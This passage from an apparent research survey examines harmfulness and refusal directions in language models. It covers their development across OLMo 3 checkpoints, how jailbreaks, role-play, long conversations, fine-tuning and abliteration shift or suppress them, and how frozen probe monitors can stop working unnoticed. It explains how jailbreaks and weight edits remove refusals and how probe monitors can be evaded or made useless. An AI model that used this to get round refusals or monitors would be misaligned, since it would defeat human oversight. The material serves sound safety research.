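Llorente-Saguer concludes that each reading concentrates the harm signal along one direction, but the toy example suggests a more cautious interpretation. The removed direction was the difference between the averages of the harmful and harmless training prompts, so removing it made those averages equal. A large drop is therefore expected even if the model represents harm in many places. Shah and colleagues removed probe weights instead, which can leave most of that difference intact. This may explain why their refitted probes did so much better.

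The scores in the last two rows also stay unchanged largely because of the geometry. Removing one of two directions that are 73 degrees apart leaves about 96% of the other's length (sin 73°). The main finding is therefore the angle, which shows how much a harm direction depends on how a researcher reads the activations.

The model might not use either direction in its computation. The highest-value reading can take each coordinate from a different token, so the resulting vector may not match any single activation. Later layers do not receive this vector, because attention combines information from different tokens by weighted averaging. A direction fitted to it can therefore detect harmfulness very well even if the model does not use that direction. The post-instruction token does affect the model's reply, but a direction found there probably mixes harmfulness with refusal.

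Part of the apparent conflict between one direction and many comes from how the directions are computed. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector, however many features contribute to the difference, and changing the prompts or the reading gives another vector. The 73-degree angle therefore doesn't show that a model has two separate representations of harm. Llorente-Saguer notes that both readings could be measuring the same feature, and that these measurements can't determine whether they are. A better test would be to intervene on each direction while the model classifies requests as harmful or harmless.

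## How the directions form in pretraining and change in safety training

A language model learns to predict text before it learns to refuse, so some of this geometry may exist before safety training starts. OLMo 3 7B is the best model for checking this because its *checkpoints*, the copies saved throughout training, are public. Its pretraining has three stages: a long main run, a shorter mid-training run and a run on long documents. Three more stages turn the resulting base model into a chat model. The model learns to imitate example replies in *supervised fine-tuning*, learns to favour the better of two replies in *preference optimisation*, and receives rewards for good replies in *reinforcement learning*. These later stages teach the model much besides refusing, so a change that appears during them may have little to do with safety.

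### Harm categories across 39 checkpoints

Maruyama and Pace, whose wording controls were described earlier, studied 39 checkpoints. They computed a direction for each of seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and a general direction from a balanced mixture of the categories. They took all the directions from layer 15, which gave the best AUROC in the finished chat model.

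The cosines between the category directions and the general direction changed sharply over roughly the first thousand steps, then barely changed for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction, while privacy violations stayed far from it. But some of this arrangement existed before training began, when only the words of the prompts could have produced it. The categories also share their harmless prompts, as the 55 probes in the previous section did, which makes their directions more alike. The early leveling of the cosines is therefore weak evidence that the model learns early how kinds of harm relate to one another.

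The directions kept moving after the angles between them had settled. When Maruyama and Pace compared the general direction at every pair of checkpoints, they found three groups within which it was highly similar: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and everything from supervised fine-tuning onwards. The largest shift came between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and most of it persisted in the final chat model. They don't know how many training steps separate the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, so a long gap could account for some of the shift's size.

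The average activation for harmless prompts tended to shift at the same points in training as the averages for harmful ones, which suggests that training reorganised the whole activation space, including the harm directions. But supervised fine-tuning also moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the general direction. Rotating the whole space can't explain that change, because a rotation preserves the angles between directions.

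Maruyama and Pace then used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished chat model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its replies incoherent and didn't reliably control refusal, even after rescaling. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly and predictably. Adding even a small multiple of a direction from after supervised fine-tuning raised the rate a lot. Subtracting a direction lowered it only slightly, which fits the earlier evidence that something besides harmfulness can trigger refusals.

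They suggest that stable harmfulness features appear only after a certain point in pretraining, and that safety training makes a model more sensitive to them. The experiment can't establish either claim, because it steered only the finished model. An early direction might have worked in its own checkpoint but failed in the finished model because the representation space rotated during later training. Directions taken after fine-tuning may steer better because they are closer to the finished model's own. A fairer test would steer each checkpoint along its own direction, and would need to measure something other than refusal, which the early checkpoints haven't learned.

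Detection tests give a similar date. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards separated harmful from harmless prompts in later pretraining and in the chat model, whereas those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated them less well after fine-tuning. The date is rough because the test prompts still contained wording cues, and even the direction from the untrained model reached a high AUROC when applied to late checkpoints.

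### Moral content and refusal in OLMo 3

Reblitz-Richardson tracked two other parts of the geometry through OLMo 3's training, starting with the moral subspace. The table shows the cosine similarity between this subspace and its form at the end of pretraining.

| Checkpoint | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.869 |
| End of pretraining | 0.999 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.757 |
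| During reinforcement learning | 0.757 to 0.759 |

The value of 0.999 means little by itself, since a model near the end of pretraining should resemble the model at the end. The single drop to 0.757 (an angle of about 40 degrees), followed by almost no change, is more informative. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the rotation.

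The refusal direction develops differently. A base model hasn't learned to refuse, so Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor by taking the difference between the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, at the same template token used for the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine between the precursor and the refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of 81 degrees. This is still above chance, since 95% of random directions drawn to match the activations' variation had a cosine below 0.070.

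Reblitz-Richardson computed each direction separately on two halves of the prompts. The two versions agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99, so noisy estimates don't explain the low value. The precursor also wasn't slowly turning into the refusal direction. It settled into its final form over 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, while its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

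Reblitz-Richardson compares the 0.155 for refusal with the 0.999 for moral content, but 0.757 is a fairer comparison because it also covers the change from base model to chat model. The gap is still large, though some of it may come from where the directions were read. The moral subspace comes from averages over the tokens of ordinary text, whereas the refusal direction comes from a template token that has no special role in a base model. Safety training had to give that token a role, so a new direction there is less surprising than one in the middle of a sentence would be.

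In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in other model families, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The direction separating true from false statements was highly similar in base and chat models, but the refusal direction was not. When they swapped the refusal directions between models, the chat model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had a limited effect in the chat model.

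That second result complicates Reblitz-Richardson's description of refusal as newly constructed. If a base model starts refusing when researchers add a chat model's refusal direction, its later layers can already turn that direction into a written refusal. Safety training may therefore create a new signal that uses mechanisms the base model already has.

### Separating harm without learning to refuse

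The most direct way to measure how much separability safety training adds is to run the same test on a base model and its chat version. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and two OLMo 2 models. It used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, which made wording a weaker cue. A classifier that used only words had an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on these prompts, compared with 0.992 when the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

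Lee and colleagues gave the base and chat versions of each model the same tokens, including the chat template, and trained a new probe on the last token in each version, at four depths. AUROC ranged from 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and from 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. The chat model scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.043. They conclude that the separability comes from pretraining.

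The gap looks small partly because the AUROC can't go above 1. In Llama at layer 14, it rose from 0.944 in the base model to 0.972 in the chat model, so the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 5.6% to 2.8%. Across the 12 comparisons, the chat models made 42% to 57% fewer such errors. The base models do score "almost as well", but the improvement could matter to a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

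The improvement may reflect the chat model's upcoming refusal rather than better recognition of harm, because a probe on the last template token can pick up both. Probing both models at the last instruction token would reduce this problem.

Llorente-Saguer's main measurement, which used no chat template, showed a smaller difference. Within each of the four model families, the AUROC of the optimised direction varied by at most 0.013 between the base, chat and abliterated versions. However, the prompts in this measurement were easier to separate, which left less room for any version to do better.

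### How safety training moved Gemma 3's direction

If a base model and its chat version both separate harmful prompts, a developer might be able to fit a probe once and use it on both. Llorente-Saguer tested this by applying each base model's difference-in-means direction to the chat model. The table compares this direction with one fitted to the chat model itself, using the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

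| Model | Angle between the two directions | Detection with the chat model's direction | Detection with the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18° | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 17° | 82.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39° | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73° | 75.1% | 17.5% |

In the first three models, the base model's direction lost at most about seven percentage points when applied to the chat model. In Gemma 3, it caught 70.6% of harmful prompts in the base model but only 17.5% in the chat model. The chat model's direction caught only 17.9% in the base model.

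A threshold shift can't have caused the drop in detection, because Llorente-Saguer set the cut-off for each model tested so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Fitting a new direction brought detection back to 75.1%, so the information was still linearly readable after safety training, but along a different direction.

The AUROC reflected little of this, falling only from 0.979 to 0.922, which many people would still consider a good score. If the harmful and harmless scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.922 would correspond to a detection rate of about 37%. The actual rate was less than half that, perhaps because a few harmless prompts scored unusually high along the old direction and raised the cut-off.

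The reason Gemma 3 differs is unknown. Llorente-Saguer tested it at only one size, so the rotation may not occur in larger Gemma models. In Qwen3.5, the only family tested at several sizes, the angle was 16 to 18 degrees in models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Detection fell most in the 4-billion-parameter model, from 90.7% to 81.3%.

A useful experiment would be to learn a mapping from the base model's activations to the chat model's using ordinary text, then apply it to the base model's harm direction. If the mapped direction detected harm well, training would have rotated the whole activation space, as Maruyama and Pace's results suggest for OLMo 3. If it didn't, training would have changed the representation of harm in particular. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer can't assume that a probe fitted before safety training will work afterwards, and a high AUROC isn't enough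 to confirm that it does.

### What safety training adds

The evidence so far suggests that chat models inherit from pretraining most of their ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that safety training mainly connects this ability to refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both claims in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

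For the first half, they trained probes on what each attention and MLP part adds to the residual stream. Averaged over layers, the probes' AUROC did not systematically rise after safety training. Lee and colleagues did find small but consistent gains, perhaps because they probed the whole residual stream instead of each layer's additions.

For the second half, Weng and colleagues measured how much each addition pushes the model towards refusing. They converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities before and after the addition, and calculated

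refusal score = log(probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words)

If refusal words are a quarter as likely as compliance words before an MLP layer adds its output and twice as likely afterward, the ratio has grown eightfold and the score rises by log 8, or about 2.1. The average rise on harmful prompts minus the average rise on harmless ones is the amount of refusal the layer adds in response to harm.

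The total written by the MLP parts increased in all 18 pairs, while the total written by the attention parts increased in 12. The increase was specific to refusal. The MLP parts wrote refusal words about 1.1 times as strongly as comparable sets of other words in the base models, and 4.2 times as strongly in the chat models. The writing also shifted to later layers, with the last quarter of the layers contributing a median of 23% of the MLP parts' positive writing in base models and 64% in chat models.

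Part of that contrast could come from the prompts, since only the chat models received the chat template. In six of the pairs, Weng and colleagues gave both models the same input and read the same position. The MLPs still wrote more refusal in every chat model, but the layers where they wrote it varied. The increase in refusal writing is therefore better established than its move to the last layers.

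## What jailbreak prompts and long conversations do to the directions

Jailbreak prompts get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. If refusal depends on an internal signal that a request is harmful, a jailbreak could weaken that signal or stop it from leading to a refusal. If the jailbreak only stops the refusal, a monitor that probes for harmfulness could still catch it.

### Where successful jailbreak prompts land

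In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues measured three broad kinds of jailbreak prompt: persona framing, rewriting of the request, and disguising it as code. They fitted the harmfulness and refusal directions on 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They then projected successful jailbreak prompts onto both directions, and did the same for the answers, using directions fitted to answers. The results for layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B were:

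| Prompt | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high | high |
| Persona framing | high | low | high |
| Rewriting | negative | high | high |
| Code disguise | low | low | moderate |
| Harmless request | low | low | low |

A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction from the prompt should therefore do well against persona framing and badly against the other two. Rewritten prompts scored even lower for harm than ordinary harmless ones. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions.

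They conclude that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing at least one of the two directions before the answer begins. Jailbreaks that rewrite the prompt fit this only partly, since Llama answered the rewritten prompts despite their high refusal scores. A high refusal score at this layer therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

The pattern in Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent. Code-disguised prompts again overlapped with harmless ones, but persona and rewritten prompts scored moderate to high on both directions, and Qwen answered them anyway. A second analysis in the same paper, based on cosines at every layer, found negative harm scores for rewritten prompts in both models, which is hard to reconcile with the first result for rewritten prompts in Qwen.

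The comparison also lacks harmless requests in the same disguises. A prompt disguised as code may end in tokens that rarely end an ordinary request, which could change its score at the last instruction token whether or not the request is harmful.

### Role-play with matched harmless requests

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) did include this control in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless requests on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both requests in each pair in identical role-play prompts. Across four chat models, role-play cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

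They calculated one difference in means for the plain requests, r, and another for the role-play versions, δ. They then calculated how much of the original contrast remained:

retention = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A retention of 1 means the contrast along r is as strong as it was without role-play, and 0 means no contrast is left along r. If r is (3, 4), as in the toy example, and δ is (3, 1), retention is 13/25, or 0.52.

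When role-play had removed the refusal, retention on AdvBench in the later layers of three of the models was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request tokens, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the answer. So the models still separated harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but little of that separation remained along the original direction when they began to answer.

Some of this drop follows from how Chowdhury and colleagues selected the requests. The models refused the harmful requests without role-play, so the reference vector at the start of the answer includes the difference between refusing and answering. That difference disappears once the models stop refusing. The cases in which the models still refused during role-play are more informative. Retention at the same tokens was 0.26 to 0.30 in these cases, higher than in the successful jailbreaks but still far below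 1. Either a much weaker signal can be enough for a refusal, or refusals during role-play rely partly on another direction.

The two positions also have access to different text, because the request's tokens can't attend to instructions that come after them, while the tokens that open the answer can attend to the whole prompt. Good retention of the harm signal at the request therefore doesn't show that the signal would survive if those tokens could attend to the rest of the role-play.

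Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the missing contrast matters by adding r − δ back to the activations at the start of the answer. In the best settings, the models refused every request that role-play had got them to answer. But the researchers used the same requests to build the vectors and choose the settings, so these results are exploratory. Later edits on new requests also restored some refusals. One kind of edit, however, raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so an added vector can evidently restore refusal without restoring the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

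### Scores by cluster, and differences between jailbreaks

The cluster scores that Zhao and colleagues used for ordinary prompts show a similar pattern for jailbreaks. Jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores overall, meaning they were closer to accepted harmless prompts, but harmfulness scores stayed large for some kinds of jailbreak.

The negative refusal scores are unsurprising, since that score tracks whether the model goes on to refuse. The large harmfulness scores are better evidence that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal in place. For some kinds of jailbreak, but not all, the scores support the claim that models identify the prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues limit the claim this way in the paper's abstract, but in slides for a talk they apply it to jailbreak prompts generally.

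In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue that any single account of jailbreaks is likely to mislead, because different strategies may change different concepts and the same strategy may work differently for violence and hacking. Their method explains one jailbreak at a time. It runs the model on a plain request that the model refuses and on a jailbreak version that succeeds. It then copies one feature at one token from the plain run into the jailbreak run, and repeats this until the model refuses. At each step, it chooses the feature that should bring the model's first-word predictions closest to those for the plain request.

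Restoring the refusal in a Llama chat model took changes to six features on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. Needing so few changes suggests that many jailbreaks leave most of what produces a refusal intact. The changed features may not be the ones the jailbreak disturbed, since changing a different set might also have restored the refusal.

All these jailbreaks are designed to get an answer. Inputs optimised against a particular probe can also hide the signal it detects.

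### How the angle changes with depth

Chua and colleagues chose layer 27 because the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaks around layer 12 and is lowest between about layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, it has no strong peak in the middle layers. It stays between 0.05 and 0.17 (angles of 80 to 87 degrees) through most of the network, then rises sharply at the last layer.

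In layers where the cosine between the harm and refusal directions is low, moving an activation along one direction barely changes its score along the other. Chua and colleagues hypothesise that jailbreaks exploit these layers by pushing activations into regions where the refusal signal is low, whether or not the harm signal is high.

However, the harm and refusal scores come from activations at different tokens, so one can be high and the other low even if the two directions are identical. A jailbreak can therefore separate harm from refusal without a wide angle between the directions, and the layer profile doesn't show that jailbreaks depend on one.

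The profile may instead reflect how the model processes a request. In the middle layers, the template tokens may collect information about harm from the request, which would make the two directions similar. Later layers would then turn that information into a reply. Two other results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this idea. Reblitz-Richardson's swaps of request content had stopped lowering the refusal score by layer 16. When Kumar and Ahuja restored refusals, the most important changes in early layers were at the request's tokens, while in later layers their method relied almost entirely on punctuation and template tokens.

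In Llama, the main contrasts between kinds of jailbreak also hold at layers other than the one with the widest angle, though choosing that layer could exaggerate them. Persona prompts had a positive harm score from layer 12 to layer 28, rewritten prompts had a negative one at nearly every layer, and the scores of code-disguised prompts stayed near zero throughout.

### Why the harm signal returns in the answer

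To measure harm while a model is writing, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: harmless answers, refusals, and harmful answers, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. They then fitted two more directions:

harm in the answer = μ(harmful answers) − μ(harmless answers)

refusal in the answer = μ(refusals) − μ(harmful answers)

The model's answers to persona and rewritten prompts scored about as high on both directions as its answers to plain harmful requests. The rewritten prompts themselves lacked a harm signal, but one appeared once the model started to answer.

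A likely reason is that each new token can attend to the answer so far, and a harmful answer has to include the harmful instructions even if the request looked innocent. This would also explain why answers to code-disguised prompts had only moderate scores, since an answer written as code may stay partly disguised.

Chua and colleagues describe this as the model recognising harmful content while generating it. The measurement alone shows only that activations during these answers resemble those during other harmful answers. Harmful and harmless answers differ in topic and vocabulary, so the direction might detect subject matter rather than harmfulness. They also took each group's score at the token where its signal peaked, so a brief rise would look the same as a steady one. A monitor would have to find that peak without information about the kind of prompt.

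The high refusal scores are more surprising, because the refusal direction for answers points from harmful answers towards refusals, so a model that is giving harmful help should score low on it. Chua and colleagues interpret the high scores as a refusal signal that arrives too late to change the answer. The scores could also mean that the direction still contains some general sign of harm, particularly in Qwen, where the two answer directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

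The directions for prompts and answers aren't interchangeable either. In Qwen, the harm directions for prompts and answers had a cosine similarity of 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. A developer who wants to monitor answers would therefore need to fit a probe on answers. The HARC training method, described in a later section, uses both prompt and answer positions for this reason.

### The same answer after a longer conversation

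Some jailbreaks spread a harmful goal over several messages. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that at first refused harmful requests became much more likely to comply when a simulated user persisted. Nearly all replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe by a depth of 11. The simulated user's messages later became safer, but the models' replies didn't recover to the same extent, which suggests that the earlier exchanges still influenced them. The study measured behaviour, so it doesn't show what happened to the harm signal.

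In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied activations in Llama 3 8B and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against single-prompt jailbreaks. They used five successful attacks that escalated gradually. They trained a small neural network on ordinary exchanges of one request and one answer to classify individual answer tokens as harmful or harmless. It was at least 99.7% accurate on new exchanges of this kind. They then kept the harmful final answer from each attack fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model could see.

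As more turns of the conversation were included, the classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop once the second-to-last turn was present. With the whole conversation included, the answer was closer to the harmless examples. When a plain statement of the attacker's goal replaced the conversation, the same answer moved back towards the harmful examples. The classifier was therefore responding to more than the words in the answer.

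This conflicts with the idea that a harm signal reliably returns in the answer. But the attacks were different, and a gradual conversation may give the answer an innocent context that a single disguised prompt doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model stays in a harmless region from one turn to the next because each message lacks an explicitly harmful context.

Long conversations might also produce this result by lowering every score, including those for harmless answers. Five harmful conversations can't rule this out without harmless ones of similar length for comparison. A new threshold would correct for such a shift, but not for a change that left harmful answers scoring below harmless ones.

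### How a direction can reverse

Lampinen and colleagues found the more serious kind of change in a different property, factuality. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, and yes-or-no questions with a known answer, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They balanced the questions so that "Yes" was correct as often as "No". Fitting the direction took four steps:

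1. Give the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Save the activation at the answer token in every layer.
3. Train a logistic probe on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from false ones.
4. Use the remaining questions to choose a layer where the probe works well.

Because the researchers supply both answers, they can see how the model represents an answer that it wouldn't have given itself. They summarised the separation with a *margin score*:

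margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over the questions q. If the factual answer to one question scores 3 and the false answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means the probe, on balance, ranks false answers above factual ones.

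Like the AUROC, the margin isn't affected by a threshold shift, so a margin that turns negative reflects a real change in the ranking.

In the simplest test, the prompt instructed the model to treat it as "opposite day" and give the opposite of each real answer, then showed two example questions with false answers. By the end of this short exchange, the margin for basic science facts had turned negative. A direction fitted in the same way to questions about ethics also reversed. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but with noisier results.

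The model's behaviour had reversed too. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as expected if it was following the opposite-day instruction. The original direction may therefore have tracked which answer was appropriate in the conversation, which is normally the true one. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by what is true. The new probe had to find a direction that worked both with and without the instruction.

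### Role-play reverses some facts and leaves others

They then replayed two scripted role-play conversations to the model, as if it had written its side of them. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. After each stage, they asked the model general questions and questions about the conversation's topic.

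The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for topic-specific questions turned negative in both conversations, even along the direction fitted to resist the opposite-day trick. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness role-play | After the chakras role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
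| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the stronger evidence, and Lampinen and colleagues included it because the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. A conversation that Gemma had taken part in gave similar results to the scripts, so the reversal doesn't depend on someone else having written the conversation.

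A developer could easily miss this pattern by testing a probe mid-conversation with only standard questions. The probe would still work on those questions, even while it ranked answers about the conversation's own topic in reverse order.

The reversals seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the topic-specific margin much of the way back but did not make it positive. Lampinen and colleagues argue that such quick changes fit role-playing better than a lasting change in what the model knows.

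Stories moved the margin much less than the role-play did. It barely changed when a user asked for science fiction and the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model becoming conscious. It seems to matter whether the model has been presenting an unusual claim as its own, since having the claim in the text is evidently not enough. This resembles the earlier finding that a persona can change whether a model refuses, although here the persona changes a score for truth.

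The effect of steering can also reverse. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token before the answer and added it to push the model towards "Yes". This worked on the chakras questions without a conversation, but after the chakras role-play it pushed the model away from "Yes". On the consciousness questions, it had much the same effect before and after the conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

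The study covers only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. The reversals were also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, perhaps because smaller models make less use of a long context.

### Does harmfulness reverse too?

Lampinen and colleagues' closest measure to harmfulness is ethics. They tested it only on opposite day and only with a direction fitted without opposite-day examples. That direction may therefore have tracked the expected answer, as the first factuality direction seems to have done. Whether a more robust ethics direction would reverse in role-play is unknown.

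Harmfulness probes also differ from the factuality probe in that they usually score a request before any answer exists, while the factuality probe scores an answer already in the conversation. A model could play a character who makes false claims and still register a request for a weapon as harmful. The role-play results from Chowdhury and colleagues suggest this, since most of the contrast survived at the tokens of the request, but each of their prompts was a single message.

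In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) measured harmfulness over whole conversations. They ran three automated attack methods on chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and generated ordinary dialogues about harmless goals for comparison. They fitted harmfulness directions at the last token of the user's message in three ways: on single requests, on the same requests after harmless filler turns, and on the final turns of attacks and ordinary dialogues. The training goals came from 100 topic-matched pairs in JailbreakBench, and the test goals were 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from another collection.

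The AUROC rose as the attacks progressed, most clearly for the direction fitted on final turns. It was generally higher with the full conversation as input than with only the latest message, so the earlier turns contributed to the separation. There was no sign of a general reversal, which would have pushed the AUROC below 0.5. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't succeed by hiding harm from the model.

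They acknowledge a simpler explanation for the rise. Attacks tend to become more explicit, so the later messages may just be easier to recognise as harmful. The test goals also weren't matched by topic, so wording and subject alone could separate many of these conversations. The harmful goals included hacking and weapons, while many of the harmless ones were trivia questions, such as one about entry fees for the Grand Canyon.

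Directions fitted to different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarities, and each usually worked best on the method it was fitted to. A probe fitted to one kind of attack may therefore miss some others. The directions could differ because the model represents harm differently in each kind of conversation, but the attack methods also differ in style, and a difference in means would capture those differences too.

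Husieva and Alvarez also report that harmfulness is only weakly aligned with refusal. But they derive their "refusal" direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and an attack can fail without a refusal, for example when the answer is vague or useless. Unless failed attacks are a good proxy for refusals, the result doesn't show that harmfulness and refusal are also separate in long conversations.

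A direct test of reversal would keep the requests the same and change only the conversation before them. Researchers could write minimal pairs of harmful and harmless requests, some on the topic of a role-play and some unrelated to it. They would add each request after every turn of the role-play and after every turn of an ordinary conversation of the same length. They would then score each request at its last instruction token, along a direction fitted on requests with no conversation before them. Husieva and Alvarez used part of this design when they placed fixed requests after harmless filler.

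The margin score would then distinguish between the possible outcomes. If every score shifted by the same amount, the margin would stay the same and a monitor would only need a new cut-off. If the margin shrank in both conversations, length would be the likely cause. If it turned negative only for requests on the role-play's topic, harmfulness would be behaving as factuality did in Gemma, and the monitor would rate the harmful requests in that conversation as safer than the harmless ones.

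## What fine-tuning and weight editing do to the directions

Fine-tuning and weight editing affect every later request because they change the model's weights, whereas a jailbreak or a long conversation changes only its input. Anyone with a copy of an open model can do either, and some companies let customers fine-tune the models they host. According to Lee and colleagues, a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to remove a chat model's refusals. A monitor that scores requests for harmfulness would be especially useful in such a model, but only if the signal it uses remains after the change.

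### Why a model can stop refusing and still register harm

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make a set of example answers more probable, and the training loss usually covers only those answers. When the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, the training does not reward the model for representing the requests as harmless. It succeeds once the model's internal signal that a request is harmful no longer leads to a refusal. The training does nothing to preserve that signal either, so researchers have to measure whether it remains.

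Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the models' harmfulness belief, which measures whether a request's activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. This suggests that the harm signal survived. But the measure compares two similarities, so a change that affects both equally cancels out, and a probe's old cut-off might no longer work.

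Abliteration is a more targeted change. It takes every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream and removes the part that writes along the refusal direction u:

W′ = W − uuᵀW

After this edit, no layer can write along u, but what the layers write perpendicular to u is unchanged. The harm directions that Llorente-Saguer found in small chat models were about 73 degrees from a refusal direction computed with Arditi and colleagues' method, so the edit should leave most of the harm signal in place.

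The separation lasts after abliteration. Directions optimised for AUROC scored within 0.003 of each other in the chat and abliterated versions of each model. The results for the plain difference in means are slightly less reassuring. The table shows how many harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false alarm rate, with a direction fitted separately to each version.

| Model | Angle between the two directions | Detection in the chat model | Detection in the abliterated model |
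|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21° | 64.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 11° | 82.1% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42° | 82.7% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26° | 75.1% | 71.2% |

Detection fell by 4 to 13 percentage points in all four models. The size of each drop is uncertain because only seven or eight harmless prompts determine the cut-off.

### A probe frozen before harmful fine-tuning

A developer who has deployed a probe needs to know whether it will still work, with the same weights and cut-off, after the model is fine-tuned. Lee and colleagues tested this in six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. They fitted logistic probes to the original models at four depths, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned each model three times, each time on a different sample of 100 harmful requests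 with compliant answers, and applied the original probes unchanged.

The fine-tuned models refused at most 6% of AdvBench prompts, down from at least 91% before fine-tuning. Across the 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, the frozen probes had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. But in 49 of the 72, their accuracy at the old cut-off was 60% or less, compared with 50% for guessing.

The six prompts from the first section show how both results can hold at once. Suppose fine-tuning lowers every score by 4 and the cut-off stays at 4.5.

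| Prompt | Label | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | harmful | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Write an email that tricks people out of their passwords | harmful | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| How do I poison a dog? | harmful | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| How do I bake bread? | harmless | 1.4 | −2.6 |
| Write an email thanking my colleagues | harmless | 1.8 | −2.2 |
| How do I train a dog? | harmless | 2.8 | −1.2 |

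Every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is still 1. But all six scores are now below the threshold of 4.5, so the detector labels everything harmless. It is right only about the three harmless prompts, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Lee and colleagues found good evidence of such a shift. The further a probe's average score had moved, the lower its accuracy tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.80. On a test set of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, some frozen probes classified about a third of the prompts correctly, the same accuracy as a detector that labels every prompt harmless. A monitor that does this raises no false alarms, so an operator might not notice that it has stopped working.

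*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that in models trained against a fixed probe, probe scores similarly fell for both harmful and benign answers, but the two remained separable.

### How much of the AUROC to believe

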